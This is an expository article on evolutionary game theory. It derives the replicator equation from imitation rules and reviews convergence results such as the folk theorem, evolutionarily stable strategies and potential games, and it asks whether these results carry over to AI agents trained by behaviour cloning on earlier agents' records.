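# Replicator dynamics and behaviour cloning: do convergence guarantees carry over to populations of AI agents?

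## Two meanings of imitation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour in a population changes as its members interact and earn payoffs. John Maynard Smith and George Price launched it in 1973 with a paper on conflict between animals. Its best-known equation, the replicator equation, describes strategies that spread when they earn more than the population's average and dwindle when they earn less. Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method that dates from about 1990, in which a program learns to act by predicting the recorded actions of a person or another program that can already do the task. Both fields call what they study imitation, and both have used the phrase "imitation learning", but the terms mean different things in each field.

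For a long time, the difference between these two meanings mattered little. But developers now train AI agents on records of earlier agents, and when those agents also interact, they form a population that changes by copying. Mathematicians have proved many results about where such populations end up, though those results concern populations in which payoffs determine whom an agent copies.

### Games, populations and equilibria

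A game specifies its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff that each player receives for every combination of strategies. A payoff is just a number. Biologists read it as offspring, economists as a measure of what the player prefers. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource: a Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove displays and gives way if the other escalates. With the numbers used from here on, the row player earns:

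| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | 4 |
| Dove | 2 | 3 |

So a Hawk that meets a Dove earns 4, and the Dove earns 2. In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sandholm (2007) describes the same game using a resource worth v and an injury that lowers the payoff by c, where c is larger than v. The table uses v = 2 and c = 4, then adds 2 to every payoff to keep them all positive, which doesn't change how the strategies compare.

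A mixed strategy chooses at random among basic ("pure") strategies, with a set probability for each. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* is flipping a fair coin to choose between Hawk and Dove. A population state lists the share x_i of agents using each strategy i, and the shares sum to one. If 70 of 100 animals are Hawks and the rest are Doves, the state is (0.7, 0.3). Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* that the same list of numbers can represent a population's shares or one player's probabilities. But a population in which each animal is a Hawk or a Dove for life is different from one in which every animal flips a coin.

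Suppose that animals meet at random and that a share h of them are Hawks. A Hawk then earns h × 1 + (1 − h) × 4 = 4 − 3h on average, and a Dove earns 2h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − h. Both earn 2.5 when h is one half. Hawks earn more than Doves when h is below one half and less when it is above, so any process that favours the higher earner pushes the population back towards half Hawks. The mix is stable in this sense, although every animal would earn 3 if all were Doves.

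A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Hawk-Dove, two players who both flip the fair coin are at a Nash equilibrium, because Hawk and Dove each earn 2.5 against a coin-flipper. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone earns less. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium in Sandholm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because against a defector a player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The coin-flipping equilibrium of Hawk-Dove is not strict, because a player who switches to Hawk or Dove still earns 2.5. Hawk-Dove does have strict equilibria in which one player is the Hawk and the other the Dove, but a single population whose members all play the same role has no way to settle who plays which.

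Maynard Smith wanted a notion of stability that did not require a strict equilibrium. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, earns more than any rare alternative that enters the population. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) splits this into two conditions. The invader must do no better against the resident than the resident does against itself. If it does equally well, the resident must do better against the invader than the invader does against itself. In Hawk-Dove, every invader ties on the first condition, so stability depends on the second. An invader that plays Hawk with probability q earns 2.5 against the coin-flipping residents, exactly what they earn against each other. But a coin-flipper earns 3.5 − 2q against the invader, while the invader earns 3 − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is 2(q − ½)², which is positive for every q except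 one half, so the coin-flip is evolutionarily stable. For instance, a pure Hawk invader earns 1 against another Hawk, where a coin-flipper would earn 1.5.

In machine learning, a policy is a map from what an agent observes to probabilities over its actions. For example, a policy might be to escalate nine times in ten at a full food patch and once in ten at a bare one. Policies become useful in a Markov game, which moves through a sequence of states. In each state, the players' joint actions determine both the rewards and the next state. Hawk-Dove becomes a Markov game if every fight tramples the food patch and leaves less to contest next time.

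Real policies are seldom exactly at an equilibrium, so researchers also need to measure how far off they are. The Nash gap is the most that a player could gain by deviating from a given set of policies. If both players always play Dove, each earns 3 and could earn 4 by switching to Hawk, so the gap is 1; if both flip the coin, it is 0. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and for these it defines the gap as the sum of the two players' largest possible gains. Under either definition, the gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

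### Copying those who earn more

In evolutionary game theory, agents compare payoffs before they imitate. In the standard picture, as Sandholm describes it, each agent has an alarm clock that rings at random times. When it rings, the agent picks another member of the population at random and looks at that member's strategy and payoff. If the other member's payoff is higher, the agent switches to that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference; otherwise, it keeps its own. This is one example of a copying rule (a "revision protocol" in the literature), which determines whom an agent copies and with what probability.

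Take the population with 70 per cent Hawks. Hawks there earn 1.9 on average and Doves 2.3. A Hawk that happens to look at a Dove will sometimes switch, a Dove that looks at a Hawk never will, and the share of Hawks falls. In a large population this rule produces the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄),

where f_i is the payoff to strategy i in the current state and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Nobody in this story knows the payoff table or the population state, and nobody calculates a best reply.

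However, each agent has to see what another agent earns, which is a stronger requirement than it looks. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) use "imitation learning" to mean this tradition, in which individuals copy more successful peers, and they doubt that it describes people well. They cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for roughly 62 per cent of strategic choices. They also cite newer experiments in which people often respond to what others do rather than what they earn, which is reasonable because actions are usually easier to see than incomes. Copying of this kind is closer to behaviour cloning, the other meaning of imitation, than to the replicator equation.

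### Fitting a policy to a demonstrator

In machine learning, imitation starts from a set of recordings. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation as acquiring a policy by observing one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". The dataset is typically a list of pairs (s, a), where s is a state and a is the action the expert took in it. The learner's objective is to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that this is commonly confused with finding better strategies than the expert's, which only some special methods are designed to do.

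Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to do it. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits the method to Pomerleau in 1991 and treats it as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that teaches a program to label photographs. Among all the policies π that the learner can represent, training looks for the one that makes the recorded actions most probable:

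π̂ = the π that maximises Σ log π(a | s),

with the sum running over all recorded pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) writes the same thing as minimising a logarithmic loss, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, as minimising the negative log-likelihood.

When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the maximum has an exact solution. Write N(s, a) for the number of times action a appears in state s, and N(s) for the number of times s appears at all. For each state, the task is to choose probabilities that sum to one and maximise Σ N(s, a) log π(a | s). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so the ratio N(s, a)/π(a | s) has to be the same for every action that occurs. This gives

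π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s).

In each state, the clone takes each action as often as the demonstrator did. For a state that never occurs in the data, the formula would divide by zero, so Freihaut and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all actions, a convention that nothing in the data supports.

If this learner is given 1,000 recorded moves from the population with 70 per cent Hawks, about 700 of them will be Hawk, and it will play Hawk with probability 0.7. Doves in that population earned 2.3 and Hawks 1.9, but the formula doesn't include payoffs, so they cannot affect the result. Behaviour cloning is meant to work this way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes it as learning a mapping from states to actions "without explicitly modeling the reward function", and the formal setting in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* includes states,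 actions and a starting distribution but no reward.

Behaviour cloning does not compare payoffs, as imitation in evolutionary game theory does, because an engineer has already decided that the demonstrator is an expert worth copying before recording begins. Researchers have also applied cloning to games. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) traces the use of the Nash gap as a yardstick for imitation back to work by Waugh and colleagues on one-shot games, and names Tang and colleagues as the first to adopt it explicitly for imitation with any number of players. Research on games makes a stronger assumption about the experts. When Freihaut and colleagues ask how much data a clone needs, the recordings come from players who are already at a Nash equilibrium. The clone only has to preserve that equilibrium, whereas a population of agents that learn from one another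 must first find one, without anyone having established that its members are experts.

### Copying in a loop

Several kinds of training already feed the output of one generation of models to the next. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that this happens whether or not a developer intends it, because people post a released language model's useful answers on the web, and the next model trains on the web. Their example is GPT-3.5, whose training data included text that users had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share. Corrêa and colleagues expect the logs of AI agents to enter training data in the same way. In their simulation of the process, a model attempts a set of planning puzzles, a checker discards the failed attempts, and the next model trains on the successful ones from this and all earlier generations. The puzzles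 have a single player, so the value of a solution does not depend on what the rest of the population is doing, whereas the value of a strategy in Hawk-Dove depends almost entirely on that.

Deliberate versions are common. *SIRI* (2025) summarises a line of work on reasoning models in which the current model generates a dataset, a second model scores it, and developers fine-tune the base model on the result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a computer-operating agent in repeated rounds, with updated "teacher" policies producing new demonstrations for the tasks that the agent still fails. The developers filter the demonstrations for quality, then train a fresh model on the refreshed data from the same early checkpoint, whereas Corrêa and colleagues continue training the previous generation. So an agent may be a replacement for its predecessor or a retrained version of it. Many of the demonstrations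 in *Qwen-CUA* come from the teachers and from humans, so it is only partly a case of a population copying itself.

Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output, is closely related to imitation learning, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish the two because the student network receives more information in distillation. If a driving policy turns right with probability 0.8, a distilled policy is trained on that probability, whereas a cloned policy is trained only on the recorded right turn. For policies stored as tables, the two methods agree once there are enough recordings for the observed frequencies to settle near the true probabilities. With ten recordings they may well differ, and the difference is a source of random error that the replicator equation leaves out.

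A population of agents plays a game in which each agent receives its own payoff, not a team score, and one agent's success may be another's loss. Their play is recorded and used to build new policies, which replace or update the old agents, and the new population plays again. The new policies may be built from all recordings equally (plain cloning), from recordings weighted in proportion to the payoff each one earned (payoff-weighted cloning), or only from recordings above a payoff threshold (filtered cloning). The policies may be exact tables of frequencies or neural networks that only approximate them. The question is for which of these arrangements the theorems about the replicator equation still hold.

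## How copying the successful produces the replicator equation

Biologists first derived the replicator equation from reproduction, with payoffs standing for offspring. Economists later derived it from a copying rule called pairwise proportional imitation, which Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, credit to Helbing. This is the alarm-clock rule from the previous section, with the probability of switching to a higher earner's strategy equal to k times the difference in payoff. The constant k measures how readily agents switch and must be small enough that no probability exceeds one.

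### From single switches to population shares

Suppose that each agent's clock rings once per unit of time on average, and take two strategies, i and j, over a short interval dt. The i-players whose clocks ring make up a share x_i dt of the population. A fraction x_j of them sample a j-player, and those agents switch with probability k[f_j − f_i]₊, where [z]₊ stands for z if z is positive and for zero otherwise. The flow from i to j is therefore

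x_i x_j k [f_j − f_i]₊ dt,

and the flow from j to i is

x_j x_i k [f_i − f_j]₊ dt.

One of the two is always zero, because only the lower earner switches. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net flow into i, and the awkward brackets disappear:

k x_i x_j (f_i − f_j) dt.

This holds whichever strategy earns more. Adding up over all j, and using the fact that the shares sum to one, gives

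dx_i/dt = k x_i Σ_j x_j (f_i − f_j) = k x_i (f_i − f̄).

This is the replicator equation running at k times its usual speed. The average payoff f̄ appears, although no agent calculates it, because comparing yourself with randomly chosen agents amounts, on average, to comparing yourself with the population average. The factor x_i appears because agents can only copy strategies they see, and they seldom see rare ones.

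In a Hawk-Dove population with 20 per cent Hawks, Hawks earn 4 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.4 on average and Doves earn 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. The population average is 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.92. With k = 1, the share of Hawks grows at 0.2 × (3.4 − 2.92) = 0.096 per unit of time. Counting the switches gives the same figure. Doves are 0.8 of the population, and a revising Dove samples a Hawk with probability 0.2 and then switches with probability 0.6. No Hawks become Doves, so the net flow is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096. The growth slows as the payoff gap narrows and stops when half the population are Hawks.

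### Why the switching is proportional

*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) gives a reason why an agent that sees another doing better should switch only some of the time. It asks which rule an agent should adopt if it knows almost nothing about its situation. In Schlag's model, each agent picks an action and receives a random payoff between a known minimum and maximum. It then sees the action and latest payoff of one other agent. It remembers nothing from earlier rounds, so a rule can depend only on the two actions and the two payoffs. Schlag compares rules including never switching, always switching, proportional imitation, and "imitate if better", which means switching whenever the other agent earned more.

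Schlag requires a rule to be "payoff increasing", meaning that if everyone uses it, the population's expected average payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and the current mix of actions. Never switching trivially meets this requirement, but "imitate if better" does not. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 10. Action A always yields 3, while action B yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so B's mean payoff is higher, at 4. An A-player who samples a B-player sees a higher payoff and switches 40 per cent of the time, while a B-player who samples an A-player does so 60 per cent of the time. More agents therefore leave B than join it, and a very large population that starts with both actions ends up entirely on A, the worse one.

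Under proportional imitation with k = 1/10, the chance of switching depends on the size of the wins. An A-player switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.28, and a B-player with probability 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18. The difference is 0.10, which is k times the gap between the two mean payoffs.

Schlag's main theorem is that a rule is payoff increasing exactly when it meets two conditions. First, an agent may only switch to the action it has just observed. Second, when an i-player with payoff x and a j-player with payoff y sample each other, the probability that the i-player switches, minus the probability that the j-player does, must equal σ(y − x), where the factor σ is zero or positive and may depend on the pair of actions but not on the payoffs. The first condition is needed because any unobserved action could be the worst one available. The second is needed because agents see individual payoffs,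 but what matters is the mean, and only a linear function of the individual payoffs is sure to average out to something that depends on the means alone.

Among the rules that pass, a larger σ gives a larger expected improvement. Several of them reach the largest possible σ, which is one divided by the range of payoffs. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it is the only one of these in which agents never copy someone who earned less. It also has the least switching and the least variable average payoff in the next round.

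One of the tied rules, "proportional reviewing" (also discussed in Schlag, 1994), needs less information because agents don't look at anyone else's payoff. An agent gives up its action with a probability proportional to how far its own payoff fell short of the maximum, then copies the agent it sampled. In the example, an A-player gives up its action with probability 0.7 and a B-player with probability 0.6, so the difference is again 0.10.

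The "payoff increasing" guarantee is weaker than it sounds when agents play a game. Schlag's theorem assumes that each action has a fixed payoff distribution. When Schlag extends the analysis to two populations that play each other, the requirement becomes that one population does better against the *current* behaviour of the other. In Hawk-Dove, the average payoff can fall from 2.92 at 20 per cent Hawks to 2.5 at the equilibrium even though every agent follows the best rule.

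### Single games and the Fermi rule

The derivation above compared average payoffs, which an agent could know only after many encounters. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for agents who compare the results of one game each. Every agent plays a single randomly chosen opponent. One agent then looks at another and, if the other's payoff was higher, copies it with a probability equal to the difference divided by Δ, the largest difference that can occur between users of the two strategies. Fontanari lists the ways in which an agent can be using strategy A after this step, adds up their probabilities and lets the population grow without limit. The terms that distinguish winners from losers cancel, as the brackets did above, and what remains is

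dx_A/dt = (1/Δ) x_A (1 − x_A)(f_A − f_B),

where f_A and f_B are now the expected payoffs. Fontanari describes the proof as non-rigorous, but it agrees with what Schlag's theorem implies.

In Hawk-Dove, Δ is 2. At 20 per cent Hawks, a Hawk that has just fought another Hawk earned only 1, so some Hawks now copy Doves. A Hawk that samples a Dove switches with probability 0.18, and a Dove that samples a Hawk switches with probability 0.48. The difference between these probabilities is 0.30, half the gap of 0.6 between the average payoffs, so the share of Hawks grows at 0.048 instead of 0.096. The population follows the same path but takes twice as long.

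Many simulations use a different rule, named after the Fermi function of physics. An agent with payoff f_i copies one with payoff f_j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_j − f_i))).

The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 every decision is a coin flip, and as β grows the agent copies higher earners almost always and lower earners almost never. The net flow between two strategies is no longer proportional to the payoff gap. Subtracting the two switching probabilities leaves tanh(β(f_i − f_j)/2), so that

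dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β(f_i − f_j)/2).

Because tanh z is almost equal to z for small z, the Fermi rule reduces to the replicator equation with k = β/2 when β times the payoff gaps is small. When β is large, it becomes the imitate-if-better rule.

This table compares five rules in the population with 20 per cent Hawks, using average payoffs. The entries are rates per meeting and may exceed one. Some are rounded.

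| Copying rule | Payoffs used | Dove copies Hawk | Hawk copies Dove | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional, k = 1 | both | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rate equal to the other's payoff | the other's | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Rate equal to own shortfall from 4 | own | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | both | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Imitate if better | both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rules give the replicator equation because the last column always equals the payoff gap. The second is a case of a more general rule in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2020), with a constant added to the payoff. The constant raises both flows equally, so it cancels. At β = 1, the value used in the simulation study *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, the Fermi rule gives a result only 3 per cent below its small-β approximation of 0.30.

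With two strategies and average payoffs, Fermi copying always moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation, though at a different speed. With single-game payoffs, it can move the population in the opposite direction. In the example with safe action A and risky action B, the net tendency to switch towards B is about +0.045 at selection strength β = 0.1 but about −0.14 at β = 1, so stronger selection favours A even though its average payoff is lower.

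The copier may not need to use payoffs. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of honey bees looking for a nest. Each scout advertises its site at a frequency proportional to the site's quality, and other bees adopt the first site they see advertised. The bees don't compare sites, but they see better ones advertised more often, so the population follows the replicator equation divided by the average payoff. In a single population, this division changes the speed but not the path. In the simulations, this worked only when each bee could reach at least about five others. When a bee had only one neighbour to copy, site quality had no effect because no other advertisement competed with that neighbour's.

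### One learner and no population

The replicator equation also describes a single agent that learns by trial and error and copies nobody. Cross learning, named after the economist John G. Cross, is one of the oldest rules of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The learner keeps a probability π(i) for each action. After taking action a and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, it sets

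π(a) ← π(a) + αr(1 − π(a)),
π(b) ← π(b) − αrπ(b) for every other action b,

where α is the step size. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, and a bigger reward does so by more.

To find the average change in π(i), note that the learner picks i with probability π(i) and then raises π(i) by αr_i(1 − π(i)), where r_i is the expected reward of action i. It picks each other action j with probability π(j) and then lowers π(i) by αr_jπ(i). Altogether, the expected change is

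απ(i)(r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the learner's average reward. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation times α.

Individual steps are much more erratic than that smooth change. In an example with α = 0.1 and the Hawk-Dove payoffs divided by 4 to bring them into range, the learner and its opponent both play Hawk with probability 0.2. If the learner plays Hawk and its opponent plays Dove, the learner's probability of playing Hawk rises to 0.28. If both play Dove, it falls to 0.185. The average change over all possible outcomes is only +0.0024.

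But with a small enough α, the learner goes through many trials before its probabilities change much, and the luck averages out. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation as the step size α goes to zero. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result with time rescaled by 1/α and convergence over any fixed, finite stretch of time. Schlag's approximation for large populations is also restricted to finite time. For any chosen number of rounds, a large enough population stays close to the predicted path with high probability. Neither result covers a process that runs forever with a fixed step size or population size. Since a convergence theorem for the replicator equation is about the infinite future, it doesn't automatically apply to the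 process that the equation approximates.

Linearity matters for learners too. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) designs learners that follow other equations from evolutionary game theory, in which agents can switch to strategies that nobody is using and the switching rates are not linear in payoffs. Updating from one reward at a time no longer gives the right average, so each learner stores its recent rewards and averages them first. The convergence proof requires the store to grow without limit while the step size shrinks even faster.

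The two derivations give the same equation because the same list of numbers can describe a population's shares or one agent's action probabilities. Drawing a random member of a population with 20 per cent Hawks is the same as drawing an action from a policy that plays Hawk with probability 0.2. Soma and colleagues show that the match extends to learning. In an infinite population where agents copy others with a probability equal to the other's payoff, the shares change exactly as one Cross learner's policy would if it applied its average update at each step. The population is then a collective learner, and each member acts as one of its trials. Soma and colleagues describe this learner as maximising the group's average payoff, which is accurate for nest sites of fixed quality but not for Hawk-Dove, where the average falls.

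The equivalence fails when the members of a population are themselves learners with mixed policies. If half the agents always play Hawk and half always play Dove, Cross learning changes nothing, because a probability of 0 or 1 never changes. If every agent instead flips a coin to choose between them, the average behaviour is the same, but each agent's policy keeps changing. We can't tell these two populations apart from a single list of shares, and *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) derives a separate equation for populations of such learners.

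### Games with different roles

So far, every agent could copy every other. Many games have roles, such as buyer and seller, and a seller gains nothing by copying a buyer's strategy. The standard treatment gives each role its own population. Agents play against the other population but copy within their own. If x and y are the two population states, and A and B are the payoff tables for the first and second roles, the equations are

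dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ay)_i − xᵀAy],
dy_j/dt = y_j [(xᵀB)_j − xᵀBy].

Here (Ay)_i is strategy i's average payoff against the second population, and xᵀAy is the first population's average payoff. Two Cross learners who play each other follow the same pair of equations, with x and y as their policies.

Roles can change the outcome completely. Suppose that in Hawk-Dove one animal is always the owner of the resource and the other an intruder, and that owners copy only owners and intruders only intruders. If a share h of owners and a share g of intruders play Hawk, the equations become

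dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2g),
dg/dt = g(1 − g)(1 − 2h).

If 60 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of intruders start as Hawks, the share of Hawks initially rises among owners and falls among intruders, both at a rate of 0.048. The two shares keep moving apart until nearly all owners are Hawks and nearly all intruders are Doves. A single population with no roles would have returned to half Hawks.

### What the derivation assumes

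1. Payoffs affect who copies whom. The copier may use both payoffs, only its own or only the other's, or may simply see successful strategies more often. If payoffs enter nowhere, the flows between any two strategies are equal and cancel.

2. The net flow between two strategies is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. The Fermi rule meets this condition only approximately, when selection is weak. With noisy payoffs, a rule that breaks it can favour the worse strategy.

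3. Agents copy whole strategies, without error. A switch turns an i-player into a j-player and never into something in between or something new. Soma and colleagues allow a strategy to be a complete policy for a game with many states, but the copier still takes all of it. People are less faithful: Schlag reports an experiment by Malawski in which over 30 per cent of individuals switched to actions other than the one they had just observed.

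4. The population is large and well mixed, so that the number of switches stays close to its expected value and any agent may sample any other. When Soma and colleagues simulated bees choosing among ten sites, 500 scouts followed the predicted path closely, while much smaller groups often settled on an inferior site.

5. Steps are small, so that payoffs are up to date when agents respond to them. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos showed that in games like Hawk-Dove, pairwise proportional imitation with large steps can overshoot the equilibrium indefinitely and even become chaotic. With the payoffs used here and k = 1, the trouble starts at a step of 4, when each agent revises about four times on outdated payoffs. If each agent revises at most once between updates, the population stays below that threshold.

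6. The copier and the agent it copies have the same role and the same payoff function. Otherwise a strategy that earned a lot for one agent may earn little for the other, and the payoff that prompted the switch is no guide to what the copier will earn.

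## Where the replicator equation converges and where it does not

The replicator equation does not converge in every game, even when all six assumptions hold exactly. A population can cycle for ever, and one that does settle can leave all its members worse off than when they started. There is therefore no general convergence guarantee that could carry over to behaviour cloning. There are only guarantees for particular classes of games, which behaviour cloning could lose, and these depend on different features of the copying process.

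### The folk theorem

A rest point is a population state that the replicator equation leaves unchanged, which happens when all the strategies in use earn the same. It is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. In a single population, a state is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy, used or unused, would earn more there than the population's average. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory in four parts:

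1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a path that starts with every strategy present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The last two parts have the same explanation. If an unused strategy would earn more than the average at a rest point, it would also do so nearby, so wherever a few agents use it, its share grows exponentially and the population moves away. At a strict equilibrium, every unused strategy would earn less than the average, so small groups of agents using one shrink. However, *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) shows that with random shocks to the process, even a population that starts close to a strict equilibrium is not certain to converge.

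The third part applies only if a path converges, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The four parts also do not hold in reverse. A population of Doves is at a rest point but not at a Nash equilibrium, since a Hawk would earn 4 there while the Doves earn 3. The half-Hawk mix is asymptotically stable but is not a strict equilibrium. When each role in a game has its own population, however, a point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium, according to the summary in *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012). That is why owners and intruders moved away from the half-Hawk mix.

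The all-Dove population never changes because there is no Hawk to copy. A short calculation makes this precise. Subtracting the growth rate of one strategy from that of another removes the average payoff and leaves

d/dt log(x_i / x_j) = f_i − f_j.

Because payoff gaps are finite, they can make a strategy's share of the population very small in finite time, but never zero. A share that starts at zero stays there, however much the strategy would earn.

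### Convergence without welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. If a share c of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2c on average and defectors earn 1 + 2c, so defectors always earn 1 more. A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators falls to 50 per cent after 4.6 units of time and to 1 per cent after 9.2. Its average payoff, 1 + c, falls from 1.99 to 1.01. For convergence, this is the best possible case, because every start with at least some defectors leads to the same strict equilibrium, in which everyone defects.

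The Stag Hunt has two strict equilibria. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always pays 3. If a share s of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4s on average, so they do better than hare hunters only if s is above three quarters. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters ends with everyone earning 4, and one that starts with 70 per cent ends with everyone earning 3. The state with exactly three quarters stag hunters is an unstable Nash equilibrium. Apart from the trivial case where both strategies always earn the same, symmetric games with two strategies and linear payoffs either behave like one of these two games or settle on a stable mix, as Hawk-Dove does.

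*Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* shows that average payoff is sure to rise in one special class, "supersymmetric" games, in which all the players in an encounter receive the same payoff. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, found a weaker guarantee for mixed equilibria. If a mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable, meaning stable under a broad family of self-interested learning rules, then no nearby joint change benefits every player. This guarantee does not extend to strict equilibria, which can be as wasteful as mutual defection.

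So and Ma's theorem holds only "up to strategic equivalence", which makes it much less reassuring. A player's gain is measured relative to what the equilibrium strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Take the half-Hawk equilibrium between owners and intruders, where each side earns 2.5. If owners switch to Hawk and intruders to Dove, the intruders earn only 2. But an intruder who still played Hawk half the time would have earned 1.5 against those Hawks, so by So and Ma's measure both sides have gained. The equilibrium therefore fails their test, which is consistent with its being unstable. The test doesn't count the harm players do to one another, so an equilibrium can pass it and still be bad for the population.

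### Evolutionarily stable strategies

An evolutionarily stable strategy attracts all nearby paths, even when it is a mixture and so cannot be strict. The proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how far the current state x is from the target mixture p:

D = Σ p_i log(p_i / x_i).

D is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. Since log x_i grows at the rate f_i − f̄, D changes at the rate

dD/dt = −(Σ p_i f_i − f̄).

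The sum Σ p_i f_i is what an agent playing p would earn in the current population, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that p is evolutionarily stable exactly when Σ p_i f_i is larger than f̄ at every other state near p. So D keeps falling until the population reaches p. A quantity that moves in one direction along every path, and stops only at rest points, is called a Lyapunov function. In Hawk-Dove, the coin-flipper's advantage is again 2(h − ½)², where h is now the share of Hawks. At 20 per cent Hawks, D is about 0.22 and falls at a rate of 0.18.

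If p uses every strategy, the inequality holds everywhere and all paths that start with every strategy present converge to p. A version of this result also covers populations whose members play fixed mixed strategies. As long as p is some average of the strategies present, the population's average strategy converges to p if it starts near p.

The same calculation covers a class of games in which strategies become less rewarding, on the whole, as they become more common. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, define a game as strictly contractive if

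Σ (x_i − y_i)(f_i(x) − f_i(y)) < 0

for any two different states x and y. Such a game has a single Nash equilibrium. Setting y equal to the equilibrium p, and using the fact that no strategy beats the average there, gives Σ p_i f_i > f̄ at every other state. D therefore falls all the way to zero, provided that the strategies used in p are present at the start.

All of this requires growth rates to be linear in payoffs. If a rule moves the population in the right direction but at a speed that is not linear in payoffs, dD/dt no longer equals the payoff advantage of p, and the argument fails with three or more strategies.

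### Potential games

Potential games need less from the copying rule. In a potential game, a single function Φ of the population state accounts for all the payoff differences:

f_i − f_j = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂Φ/∂x_j.

Agents who switch to strategies with higher payoffs then increase Φ, whether or not they know it exists. Under the replicator equation, Φ rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the population, which is zero only at a rest point. In Hawk-Dove, one such potential is Φ = h − h², where h is the share of Hawks. It rises from 0.16 at 20 per cent Hawks to 0.25 at the equilibrium while the average payoff falls, so a rising potential does not mean that the population is better off.

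Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, proved convergence for any sufficiently smooth copying rule under which the net flow between any two strategies goes to the one that earns more. The size of the flow does not matter, and its formula may differ from pair to pair. The Fermi rule meets these conditions when agents compare average payoffs.

The difficult part of Zino and colleagues' proof is excluding rest points that are not Nash equilibria. At such a point, the strategy with the highest payoff is one that nobody uses. They show that the potential is higher at every nearby state in which someone uses that strategy. A path with all strategies present therefore cannot converge to the point, because the potential would have to decrease along the path, which is impossible.

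If some strategies are missing at the start, the population converges to the Nash equilibria of the smaller game that contains only the strategies present. Suppose drivers choose roads by copying one another, and nobody has tried the fastest road. They may reach an equilibrium on the other roads and never discover the fastest one.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long convergence takes. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) studied a family of learning algorithms that add up the payoffs each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with the highest totals, with a penalty that usually keeps the policy from concentrating too quickly. One member is multiplicative weights, a discrete-time relative of the replicator equation. It multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηf_i),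 where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to sum to one.

If η is small enough, the potential never decreases. But in some two-player potential games where each player has m actions, the number of rounds these algorithms need to get reasonably close to a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially in m log m.

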